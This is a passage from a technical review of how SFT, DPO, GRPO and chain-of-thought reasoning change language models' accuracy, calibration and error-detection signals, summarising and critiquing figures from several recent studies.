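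SFT improved accuracy, ranking and calibration together, so a model's answers can improve without its confidence becoming a worse guide to its errors. Part of the reason is that the training data included the model's own answers, labeled as correct or incorrect, which trained its confidence directly. DPO and GRPO also trained on these judgments, but only SFT's loss rewards accurate probabilities for them. On the four tests with fixed labels, SFT trained the same probabilities that were used as confidence, and AUROC rose on all four. Ordinary SFT on examples of helpful answers doesn't include judgments of the model's own answers, so it may not bring the same benefit.

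The effect of SFT on accuracy also depended on whether the model had written the examples itself. When Xie and colleagues used GSM8K's original worked solutions, accuracy on that test fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they used correct solutions written by the model, accuracy rose to 94.6%. Even then, SFT lowered accuracy on TriviaQA without documents by 1.7 points.

### Confident errors in released models

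The models people download have usually been through several kinds of training. Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their instruction-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. They counted an answer as confident if its length-adjusted token probability was at least 95%. The table gives the figures for the base model first, then for the instruction-trained one. The last column shows the share of confident answers that were wrong.

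| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

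Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after instruction training. Confident correct answers also became more common, but by a much smaller factor. Raising the confidence threshold helps only a little. If a user keeps only the most confident 70% of the instruction-trained Mistral's confident answers, about 21% of those kept are still wrong.

On these figures, accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points. However, Huang and colleagues give a breakdown by question set in which instruction training raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points. The two sets of figures are incompatible. In the breakdown, the base Mistral gets 28.5% on PopQA and 45.1% on TriviaQA, which can't average to the 52.3% in the earlier figures. For Qwen3 8B, confident errors rise tenfold in the breakdown, from 92 to 924, compared with 35-fold in the earlier figures.

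Both versions show an increase of about tenfold or more, so that part of the result is fairly secure. Some independent evidence from Moore and colleagues favours the version in which accuracy fell. In their 15 pairs of models, instruction training was associated with lower accuracy on open-ended general knowledge questions and no consistent gain on multiple-choice ones.

The prompt format explains much of the increase in confident errors. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on three instruction-trained models with a bare question in place of the chat format. Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral 7B, from 924 to 378 in Qwen3 8B and from 637 to 108 in Llama 3 8B. The corresponding base models made 63, 92 and 18. Removing the chat format therefore eliminated about half of the increase in Mistral, two-thirds in Qwen and 85% in Llama. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes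 to the weights account for most of the effect, but their results support that at best for Mistral. Even without the chat format, every instruction-trained model made at least four times as many confident errors as its base model, so the weights still matter.

To see which training stage was responsible, the team followed Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released the model after each stage. The base model made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after a final round of reinforcement learning. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 8%, 12% and 13% over the same stages. The problem therefore began with SFT in this model, although SFT's loss favours calibrated probabilities and it improved calibration in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

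Huang and colleagues blame SFT's use of a single correct token as the target at each step, which penalizes a model for spreading its probability across several tokens. But pre-training uses the same kind of target, so this can't be the whole explanation. The examples seem a more likely cause. The people or models that write them often know facts that the trained model doesn't, so by imitating them it may learn to answer directly whether or not it knows the answer.

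Another series of models shows how answer length can hide this change. Mistral 7B made 186 confident errors as a base model, 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. After SFT it answered in full sentences, and its uncertainty about how to word ordinary phrases lowered the average token probability below the 95% threshold for a confident answer. With a threshold of 80%, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

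Sampling agreement did not detect these errors either. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51, almost chance, on instruction-trained ones. When they sampled ten answers to each question that had produced a confident error, 68% of the errors came back unchanged. But the 0.51 may apply only to answers with at least 95% confidence. For those answers alone, they list AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516 for a similar measure. If so, sampling agreement fails on the errors that token probability also misses, but could still be useful across all questions. That would fit Müller and colleagues' finding that an answer's frequency tracked correctness in instruction-trained models.

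### A case where the ranking improved

Hashimoto and colleagues found no general loss of ranking between an SFT version of Llama 3 8B and one trained further with RLHF. PRR fell on TriviaQA but tended to rise on German-to-English translation. A DPO version showed fewer improvements, and the gains in translation with greedy decoding disappeared. They suggest that the squeezing effect is responsible, since Ren and Sutherland found that PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF, avoids it. However, different groups released the RLHF and DPO models, so the training data and other details probably differed too.

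The TriviaQA result may reflect answer style more than confidence. Hashimoto and colleagues graded these answers by their overlap with a short reference answer. The SFT model scored 53 out of 100 and the RLHF model about 6. RLHF is unlikely to have erased that much knowledge. The RLHF model more probably wrote long answers, which overlap little with a short reference even when they are correct. If so, PRR measures how well confidence predicts brevity as much as how well it predicts correctness.

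In translation, RLHF seems to have made the output worse while improving its ranking by confidence. BLEU fell from 40.2 to 31.2, if the quality scores that appear to be in the wrong columns are put in their likely order. PRR rises when easily spotted errors are added and falls when they are corrected, so the better ranking doesn't necessarily mean that RLHF made difficult errors easier to find. Still, the result counts against the idea that preference training always makes confidence a poorer guide to quality.

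### Limiting the gap between answers

Since DPO never stops rewarding a wider gap, Huang and colleagues propose a limit. Their version, bounded dynamic margin DPO, replaces βΔ in the loss with the smaller of βΔ and a ceiling:

M_max = M₀ · exp(−γ · H_ref / log|V|)

H_ref is the entropy of the starting model's prediction for the first token of the answer, and log|V| is the highest entropy possible with a vocabulary of |V| tokens. In the main experiments, M₀ is 3.8 and γ is 1, so the ceiling is 3.8 when the starting model puts all its probability on one token and 1.4 when it gives every token the same probability. Once a pair reaches its ceiling, the loss is flat and the pair no longer changes the weights. The ceiling limits the change in odds between two training answers but doesn't limit the model's confidence in its answers to other questions, so only a test can show whether it prevents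 confident errors.

Huang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on 3,000 preference pairs for up to ten epochs. Before training, the model was 47.8% accurate and made 1,615 confident errors.

| Passes over the data | Standard DPO: confident errors | Standard DPO: accuracy | Bounded DPO: confident errors | Bounded DPO: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 47.6% |
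| 3 | 1,890 | 46.8% | 1,612 | 47.5% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 45.8% | 1,610 | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% | 1,559 | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 1,480 | 47.6% |

Bounded DPO's best result, 35% fewer confident errors than standard DPO, comes after eight passes. By then standard DPO had also lost four points of accuracy, so the comparison is with a badly overtrained model. After one pass the reduction was 2.4%. Compared with the starting model, bounded DPO after eight passes removed only 56 confident errors, or about 3%. It mainly prevents harm from long training and does little about the confident errors the model already makes. ECE still rose under bounded DPO, from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten.

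The setting β has a similar but smaller effect. Lowering β widens DPO's optimal gap. After one pass, standard DPO made 1,595 confident errors at β = 0.2, 1,630 at 0.1 and 1,701 at 0.05, while bounded DPO made between 1,591 and 1,599. On Qwen3 8B, where the gap did not grow out of control under standard DPO, adding the bound made almost no difference.

Huang and colleagues also measured how well confidence separated right from wrong among answers with at least 95% confidence. The AUROC of sequence probability was 0.612 for the starting model, 0.564 after standard DPO and 0.714 after bounded DPO. The fall after standard DPO fits the theory. The rise after bounded DPO is harder to explain, because limiting how far training can push the model should at best preserve the starting model's AUROC.

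Standard DPO did much less damage to the information inside the model. Probes of a late layer separated confident correct answers from confident errors with an AUROC of 0.809 before DPO and 0.804 after ten passes. The training mostly affected how the model turned its activations into probabilities.

### Preferring true answers

Preference training can make answers less truthful if raters like confident falsehoods. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who prefers a polished answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital to a plain "Canberra". Standard DPO would then train the model towards the error. The paper's method, F-DPO, changes the data and the loss to prevent this.

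First, GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, labels each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer in a pair is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. Then, for each pair with a factual preferred answer and a hallucinated rejected one, it subtracts a constant λ from the gap:

L_F-DPO = −log σ(β(Δ − λ))

For all other pairs, λ is zero and the loss is the standard DPO loss. Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on 45,000 pairs, including some with false answers that they had a model write. GPT-4o-mini then scored each trained model's answers from 0 to 10, and any answer below 5 counted as a hallucination.

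Standard DPO increased hallucinations in five of the seven models. F-DPO reduced them in six, compared with the models before training. In Qwen3 8B the rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%, and in Qwen2.5 14B from 7.2% to 0.8%. Only in Gemma 2 2B did the rate rise, from 9.8% to 11.6%. Swapping the mislabelled pairs helped by itself, but in most models the constant λ contributed more.

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a model could have improved its score partly by learning what this judge tends to accept. On a sample, its scores correlated at 0.8 with those of human raters. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions provide a check that doesn't depend on the judge. On these, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5 14B's score from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%. SFT scored even lower, at 37.1% on ordinary examples and 39.3% on factual ones, so its advantages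 in Xie and colleagues' experiment don't carry over to every dataset. Chaduvula and colleagues describe F-DPO's answers as more cautious and concise, so some of the fall in hallucinations may come from making fewer claims.

F-DPO is therefore good evidence that preference training can make answers more truthful. But the main results include no ECE, AUROC or Brier score, so they don't show what happened to the error signal. The loss gives some reason for concern, because it pushes for much more separation between true and false answers than standard DPO does. Standard DPO's push on a pair starts at half its maximum strength and weakens as the gap grows. With λ = 100, the value used for the main results, F-DPO's push on a pair of one true and one false answer falls to half strength only when Δ reaches 100, which means that the odds of the true answer have grown by a factor of about 10⁴³. That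 factor is less extreme than it sounds when spread over an answer of several hundred tokens.

The extra separation could improve the model's ranking if the model learns to recognize true answers in general, but it could make the remaining errors more confident if the model learns only to sound like the factual examples. Testing this would take little extra work, because the option probabilities used to compute the TruthfulQA scores would show how confident the model was in its wrong choices before and after F-DPO.

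## Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers

DPO needs pairs of answers and a judgement about which is better. When a mathematics problem has a known solution, or a program has to pass a set of tests, software can check the answer instead. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks to train a model. The model writes an answer, usually after some reasoning, and gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. The accuracy gains are often much larger than those from decoding or steering, and sometimes exceed 20 percentage points.

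### How GRPO uses the rewards

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RLVR algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each question, often eight. If answer *i* gets reward rᵢ, and the group's rewards have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the answer's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

GRPO then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less probable. The adjustment is stronger when the advantage is further from zero.

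Suppose one of eight answers is right. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. If seven of the eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights.

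GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. It therefore reinforces a lucky step in a correct answer as strongly as a sound one, and it makes a well-founded warning less likely if the answer containing it is wrong.

### Why guessing pays and doubt doesn't

Suppose the model writes "I don't know" seven times and guesses once. If the guess is wrong, all eight rewards are zero and the weights don't change. If it is right, the guess gets an advantage of 2.65 and each "I don't know" gets −0.38. Guessing therefore raises the expected reward even when the chance of success is tiny. Benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining create the same incentive, but RLVR directly updates the weights to favor guessing.

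The reward also pushes token probability past the calibrated value. Take the earlier group of questions that the model can't tell apart, where the right answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. If the model answers A with probability *p*, its average reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

Suppose a model can't distinguish between a set of questions, and A is the correct answer to 70% of them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the correct answers would train the model to give A a probability of 70%. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead pushes it towards always answering A, because that maximizes the expected reward. The model would then be wrong on 30% of the questions with a token probability of 100%. Agreement between samples wouldn't reveal these errors either, because every sample would be A.

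Stated confidence is different because the reward doesn't depend on it. Suppose a model writes its confidence after its answer, choosing "90%" six times in ten and "50%" otherwise. If the answer has an advantage of 1, a small update raises the logit of "90%" by 0.4 units when the model wrote "90%" and lowers it by 0.6 units when it wrote "50%". The average change is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. The average is zero for any advantage, because the answer determines the reward before the model states its confidence. Stated confidence can still shift, through chance or because updates to the rest of the text alter the same weights, but the reward doesn't push it in a consistent direction. The reward can consistently encourage or discourage doubts that the model writes before its answer, since they can affect which answer it gives.

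### Stated confidence near 100%

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, with a 0/1 reward and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by *s*. They trained one copy on 15,000 mathematics problems and another on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs hidden among irrelevant ones. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model often had to answer without enough information.

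The table shows accuracy, and the AUROC and ECE of stated confidence, before and after training:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.54 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.54 → 0.50 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics tests | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.56 → 0.47 | 0.39 → 0.26 |
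| Mathematics | Five other tests | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.49 |

On HotpotQA, ECE improved even though stated confidence became uninformative. The trained model gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%, so its ECE of 0.37 is about equal to its error rate. If the base model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 93%. Training then raised confidence by about 7 points and accuracy by 23, narrowing the gap between them by about 16. On the six other tests, confidence rose by about as much but accuracy hardly changed, so ECE got worse.

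The base model's stated confidence was already barely informative, so on most tests it had little room to get worse. The decline was clearer on 500 HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed as in training. Accuracy rose from 30.4% to 46.0%, while AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.50. On CommonsenseQA, one of the six other tests, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.8% and AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.50.

One of the questions with missing paragraphs was about the nationality of Jacques Sernas, a Lithuanian-born French actor. The base model noted that the text didn't give his nationality, guessed Italian and stated a confidence of 80%. The RLVR model wrote that he was an American actor. Both were wrong, but the base model's response gave readers some reason to doubt it.

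The way Damani and colleagues asked for confidence may account for part of the change. They told the base model to analyze its confidence while reasoning. They didn't tell the RLVR model to do this, and instead added an unfinished sentence after its answer for it to complete with a confidence number. When they had the RLVR model analyze its uncertainty first, its average ECE on the six other tests fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about the same as the base model's 0.40. The worse calibration on unfamiliar tasks may therefore come from the prompt rather than the training. The analysis helped less on HotpotQA, where it lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. They don't report AUROC with the analysis, so it could also have restored some of the model's ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

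The effect also depended on the starting model. The accuracy of OLMo 2 7B, an instruction-trained model, rose from 16.4% to 61.7% on HotpotQA, while its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. Qwen3 8B, which started at 61.1%, gained less than two points, and its AUROC stayed at 0.53. On the other tests, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 62.8% to 65.5% and its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.62.

### What token probability still shows

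After training on HotpotQA, the average probability of the tokens in the final answer had an AUROC of 0.72 on that test, compared with 0.50 for stated confidence. The model therefore still produced usable information about its errors, but its stated confidence reflected none of it. The probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, but recalibrating them on held-out questions could correct that. Their AUROC averaged 0.60 on the six other tests, ranging from 0.42 on the short factual questions of SimpleQA to 0.79 on the competition problems of MATH-500.

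Damani and colleagues don't report token probability for the base model, so these figures don't show whether RLVR made token probability less informative. Comparing the two trained copies gives partial evidence. On MATH-500, token probability had an AUROC of 0.79 in the copy trained on HotpotQA and 0.54 in the copy trained on mathematics. On GSM8K's school math problems, the figures were 0.78 and 0.48. The mathematics copy was much more accurate on both tests, but its token probability hardly helped find its remaining errors.

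This is probably because the model settles on an answer while it reasons. It then mostly copies that number into the final answer, giving it a high probability whether or not the working was sound. If so, training on mathematics mainly moved the uncertainty to an earlier part of the text. A test with a separate classifier supports this. Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of the base model to read the mathematics copy's solutions and predict which were right. The classifier's AUROC on the three mathematics tests was 0.78, against 0.52 for the token probability of the answer. The solutions contained plenty of evidence about errors, but using it required a second model of the same size and thousands of marked solutions.

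### More confidence during training

Damani and colleagues measured confidence only before and after training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked it step by step as they trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems with standard GRPO. Confidence, computed from the probability of the whole solution, rose on average from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

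Their formula multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. A product over several hundred tokens would be unlikely to average 0.88, so they probably adjusted for length. Either way, the figure measures the model's confidence in every word of its solution, and most of those words aren't the answer. Some of the increase may mean only that the model's writing had become more uniform.

To separate overconfidence from changes in accuracy, Ma and colleagues use the positive calibration error (PCE). It is the part of ECE that comes from bins where confidence is higher than accuracy:

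PCE = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − aₖ), over bins with pₖ > aₖ

Averaged over their five mathematics tests, the results before and after GRPO were:

| Measure | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% → 60.4% | 46.4% → 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 → 0.263 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| PCE | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.776 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

The ECE of 0.263 and the AUROC of 0.776 are averages of the scores listed for the individual tests. The paper's own averages, 0.248 and 0.796, don't match those scores.

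The main evidence that GRPO increases overconfidence is the PCE for token probability, but it is hard to interpret. The paper reports a rise from 0.312 to 0.362 on a single test, the 2024 AIME (a school mathematics competition), but its table lists 0.431 and 0.505 for that test. PCE also can't be higher than ECE, because it adds up only some of the same terms, yet the reported PCE is 0.362 and the ECE is 0.263. Ma and colleagues may have divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of by all answers. If so, PCE shows how overconfident those answers are, but not how many there are.

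The average confidence of 0.98 doesn't fit either, because ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which would be at least 0.37 on these tests. The curve of rising confidence must therefore come from other questions or a different calculation. PCE went down for stated confidence, so even the direction of the change depends on the reading.

The AUROC results are more consistent. AUROC fell on all five tests for stated confidence and on four for token probability. On MATH-500, by far the largest test, accuracy with stated confidence rose from 82.8% to 88.0% while AUROC fell from 0.566 to 0.475. The drop for token probability is small enough that correcting easy-to-spot errors could explain it. Ma and colleagues don't report the error rate among the most confident answers, which would help test that explanation.

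### Whether the reward requires collapse

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that RLVR inherently causes overconfidence. For a single question, the expected reward is the total probability the model gives to correct solutions. They state that, unless training also rewards variety, any model that maximizes this expected reward puts all its probability on one correct solution.

The claim is too strong, because the reward allows a model to collapse onto a single solution but doesn't require it. Suppose a problem has three right solutions. A model that writes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time always gets a reward of 1, and so does a model that always writes the first. According to the detailed proof in the paper's appendix, every distribution over right solutions does equally well. The proof reaches a single solution only by considering the extreme points of the set of optimal distributions,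 and an optimal model doesn't have to be at one of them.

Training can still make the model's solutions less varied before it reaches the optimum. Suppose the model writes one right solution 50% of the time, another 10% and a wrong one 40%. On average, an update changes each solution's logit in proportion to its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward of 0.6. One step of size 1 changes the three probabilities to 59%, 10% and 31%. Nearly all the probability that the wrong solution loses goes to the more common right solution. The updates shrink as the wrong solution disappears, so the less common right solution can keep some of its probability.

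Even a model that collapses completely onto one right solution isn't overconfident, since it is certain and correct. Ma and colleagues argue that this certainty carries over to similar questions, because a model's logits change smoothly with its input while the right answer can change abruptly. That is plausible, but they don't test it directly. The group of questions where the right answer is A for 70% and B for 30% gives a simpler explanation. No policy gets every question in that group right, and the reward is highest only if the model is certain of A. RLVR therefore favors certainty about an answer the model can only guess, though it doesn't require certainty about which of several right solutions to write.

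### Runs in which the ranking improved

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found the opposite effect on stated confidence. They too trained Qwen3 8B with ordinary GRPO on mathematics problems from the same source as Ma and colleagues, using three random seeds. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 43.9% to 70.6%, and the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.644 to 0.775. When they trained the model on programming problems instead, accuracy on four programming tests rose from 45.5% to 58.1% and AUROC from 0.690 to 0.753.

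The error rate also fell among the most confident half of answers in each subject, from about 29% to 7% in mathematics and from about 43% to 20% in programming. A system that answered only when the model was fairly sure would have been much more accurate after training.

ECE on mathematics fell from 0.472 to 0.199, again probably because accuracy rose. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 91% before and after training. However, it gave its higher confidence scores to different answers.

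The improvement carried over to unfamiliar tasks. The model trained on programming reached an AUROC of 0.734 on mathematics, and the one trained on mathematics reached 0.721 on programming, both higher than before training. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, AUROC on unfamiliar tasks fell to 0.50.

The difference may arise because Fan and colleagues prompted their model, in both training and testing, to point out steps in its solution that could be wrong before stating a confidence. Ma and colleagues trained their GRPO model on the original problems, without asking for confidence. A model that gets better at solving problems may also get better at finding weak steps in its own work, if it is made to look for them. But the prompt may not be the cause, because Fan and colleagues' model also became considerably more accurate and was allowed solutions of up to 8,192 tokens, against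 3,000 in Ma and colleagues' training.

Chance also affects the results. The standard deviation of AUROC across the three mathematics runs was 0.062, nearly half the average gain. Such variation is expected if the reward puts no consistent pressure on stated confidence. A single training run, which is all that most studies in this field report, is therefore weak evidence of how RLVR affects stated confidence.

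These results support the claim that a 0/1 reward does nothing to preserve the error signal, which can therefore disappear while accuracy rises by 20 points. A developer who tracks only accuracy or ECE won't notice the loss. The results don't support a general rule that RLVR damages the signal, since average AUROC hardly changed in the earlier GRPO experiment by Xie and colleagues.

### When the answer is itself a probability

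Even experts can't be certain of the answers to some questions, such as whether an experiment will succeed. A developer can train a model to predict the probability of "yes" and reward it according to what actually happened. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) used the log-likelihood as the reward, which is the logarithm of the predicted probability if the outcome was "yes" and of one minus that probability if it was "no". Training with standard GRPO produced uncalibrated predictions, even though this reward, like SFT's loss, favors the true rate on average and so should produce calibrated ones.

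The first experiment used artificial data with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model output a prediction between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category. After training with standard GRPO, it predicted 0.99 wherever the true rate was above one half and 0.01 wherever it was below. Without the division by *s*, the predictions matched the true rates.

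They then trained Qwen3 4B to predict real experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of one gene in human cells. The model had to give the probability that this would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in other genes. They tested it on genes that it hadn't seen in training:

| Algorithm | Artificial data, accuracy | Artificial data, ECE | Gene experiments, accuracy | Gene experiments, ECE |
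|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 0.239 | 67% | 0.292 |
| GRPO without division | 75% | 0.002 | 68% | 0.036 |

Accuracy here is the share of predictions on the correct side of 50%. Both versions had the same or nearly the same accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either. PPO and RLOO, two other reinforcement learning algorithms that don't divide by *s*, also gave well-calibrated predictions.

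A small example shows how the division causes the harm. Suppose the true rate is 0.8, and the model predicts 0.80 half the time and 0.95 the other half. Every prediction in a group faces the same outcome. The table shows the rewards, and the advantage of predicting 0.95 in a large group:

| Outcome | Reward for 0.80 | Reward for 0.95 | Advantage of 0.95 without division | Advantage of 0.95 with division |
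|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (80% of cases) | −0.22 | −0.05 | +0.09 | +1 |
| No (20% of cases) | −1.61 | −3.00 | −0.69 | −1 |
| Average | −0.50 | −0.64 | −0.07 | +0.60 |

Predicting 0.95 instead of 0.80 brings a small gain when the outcome is "yes" and a large loss when it is "no". On average it loses, so the true advantage is negative and training should favor 0.80. But the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.69 after a "no" and only 0.09 after a "yes". GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives the gain and the loss the same size, 1. Because "yes" is more common, GRPO then reinforces the overconfident prediction.

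If a model makes two different predictions above one half equally often and the true rate is *p*, the normalized advantage of the higher prediction is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is positive whenever *p* is above one half, however extreme the higher prediction is. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for a reward based on the Brier score, so switching to another reward that favors accurate probabilities doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

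The reported AUROC also fell, from 0.82 without the division to 0.75 with it on the artificial data, and from 0.72 to 0.69 on the gene experiments. These figures understate the damage because they measure how well the predictions separate "yes" outcomes from "no" outcomes, not right answers from wrong ones. On the artificial data, the model trained with standard GRPO always gave 99% to whichever outcome it favored, so its confidence has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A perfectly calibrated model would reach about 0.72 if the true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

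The division can't reverse the advantage in this way under a 0/1 reward. Suppose the model answers A with probability *p* on the questions where A is correct 70% of the time and B 30%. In a large group of sampled answers, the share that is right is *p* if A is correct and 1 − *p* if B is correct. The standard deviation of the rewards is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) in both cases, so dividing by it changes the size of the average advantage but not its sign. Damani and colleagues' models also became almost completely certain without the division. Removing the division fixes GRPO when the reward scores the model's reported probability, but a 0/1 reward still doesn't encourage accurate probabilities.

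## Having the model reason before it answers

RLVR usually rewards a model after it has written some reasoning, but chain-of-thought prompting, with an instruction such as "think step by step", can get many models to reason without any training. Developers train reasoning models to write long reasoning by default, but researchers can often switch it off and compare the same weights in both modes. Reasoning usually raises accuracy, most of all in mathematics, but it also changes what the token probability of the answer measures.

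### Why the final answer looks certain

Suppose a model's reasoning about a question concludes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Once the model has written "so it must be A", it gives A a probability of 99%, and it does the same for B after the opposite conclusion. If *x* is the question, *r* the reasoning and *a* the answer, the overall probability of an answer is

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

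For A this is about 60%. But the token probability of the final answer is only the last factor, for the one piece of reasoning the model wrote, and it is 99% whichever answer comes out. The uncertainty is in P(r | x), and it shows up when the model answers several times. Sampling agreement should therefore stay more informative than token probability when the model reasons first.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this effect implicit answer conditioning. They tested it in models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model gave a length as 3 inches when it was 2. Its confidence in the wrong answer rose as its reasoning approached that answer, and ended higher than when the model answered directly. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so length doesn't explain the increase.

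The token-probability measures ranked answers well when the model answered without reasoning first. Reasoning lowered their PRR, even where it raised accuracy, and the drop was larger in a model trained to reason. The PRR of agreement among ten samples stayed about the same or rose, and a form of P(True) gave mixed results. PRR depends on accuracy more than Welch and colleagues allow, because it also falls when a model corrects its easiest errors. But they report the same pattern across their datasets, including a set of pet photographs on which reasoning barely improves accuracy.

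Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, ran seven models on MMLU with and without reasoning, then looked only at the questions where a model chose the same option both times. Accuracy on those questions is the same in both modes, so any change in expected calibration error (ECE) comes from the model's confidence. With reasoning, ECE rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o. Over all questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.11, so its higher accuracy had hidden the added overconfidence.

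Fu and colleagues also found that reasoning raised the model's probability for wrong answers more than for right ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because right answers already had high probabilities and less room to rise. The ranking of right answers above wrong ones may have worsened less than the averages suggest, but they don't report AUROC, which would measure it.

The uncertainty may still be visible earlier in the text. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracked uncertainty from the start of the reasoning to the end. Uncertainty fell in a similar way whether the answer was right or wrong, but the two trajectories differed in some stretches, and their shape strongly predicted correctness in mathematics and logic.

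### Which error detectors lose most

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, compared many ways of detecting wrong answers, starting with token probability on multiple-choice questions. The table shows two of their three models, first answering directly and then reasoning step by step. R1-Distill 8B is a Llama model trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

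| Model and test | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 97.7% | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 90.2% → 95.0% | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 80.8% → 91.6% | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| R1-Distill 8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% → 87.9% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| R1-Distill 8B, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% → 72.4% | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| R1-Distill 8B, MMLU | 54.6% → 77.4% | 0.72 → 0.64 |

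Accuracy rose and AUROC fell in every row. The Llama accuracies are suspiciously high, since this model usually scores around 70% on MMLU. Part of the fall in AUROC may be harmless. On ARC-Challenge, Llama's errors dropped from about 111 to 27, and the corrected errors were probably easier to spot than the ones that remained. A user who doesn't check any answers is clearly better off with the reasoning.

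Cheng and colleagues' main experiment used four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, PopQA and HaluEval) and a set of news summaries. They tried three prompting styles: plain step-by-step reasoning, splitting the question into subproblems, and packing as many basic operations as possible into each step. They marked answers both by matching text and by similarity of meaning. AUROC fell in 440 of 768 combinations, or 57%. About half would be expected to fall if the changes had no consistent direction.

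The results behind that average vary widely between detectors. The last column below gives the mean AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B across the three question sets and both marking methods, before and after plain step-by-step reasoning. Those means and the totals in the middle column are calculated from the paper's individual results.

| Detector | What it uses | Combinations where AUROC fell | Mean AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
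|---|---|---|---|
| Stated certainty | Self-evaluation | 42 of 54 | 0.70 → 0.63 |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | Self-evaluation against other samples | 68 of 96 | 0.64 → 0.58 |
| Sharpness | Internal states | 68 of 96 | 0.71 → 0.69 |
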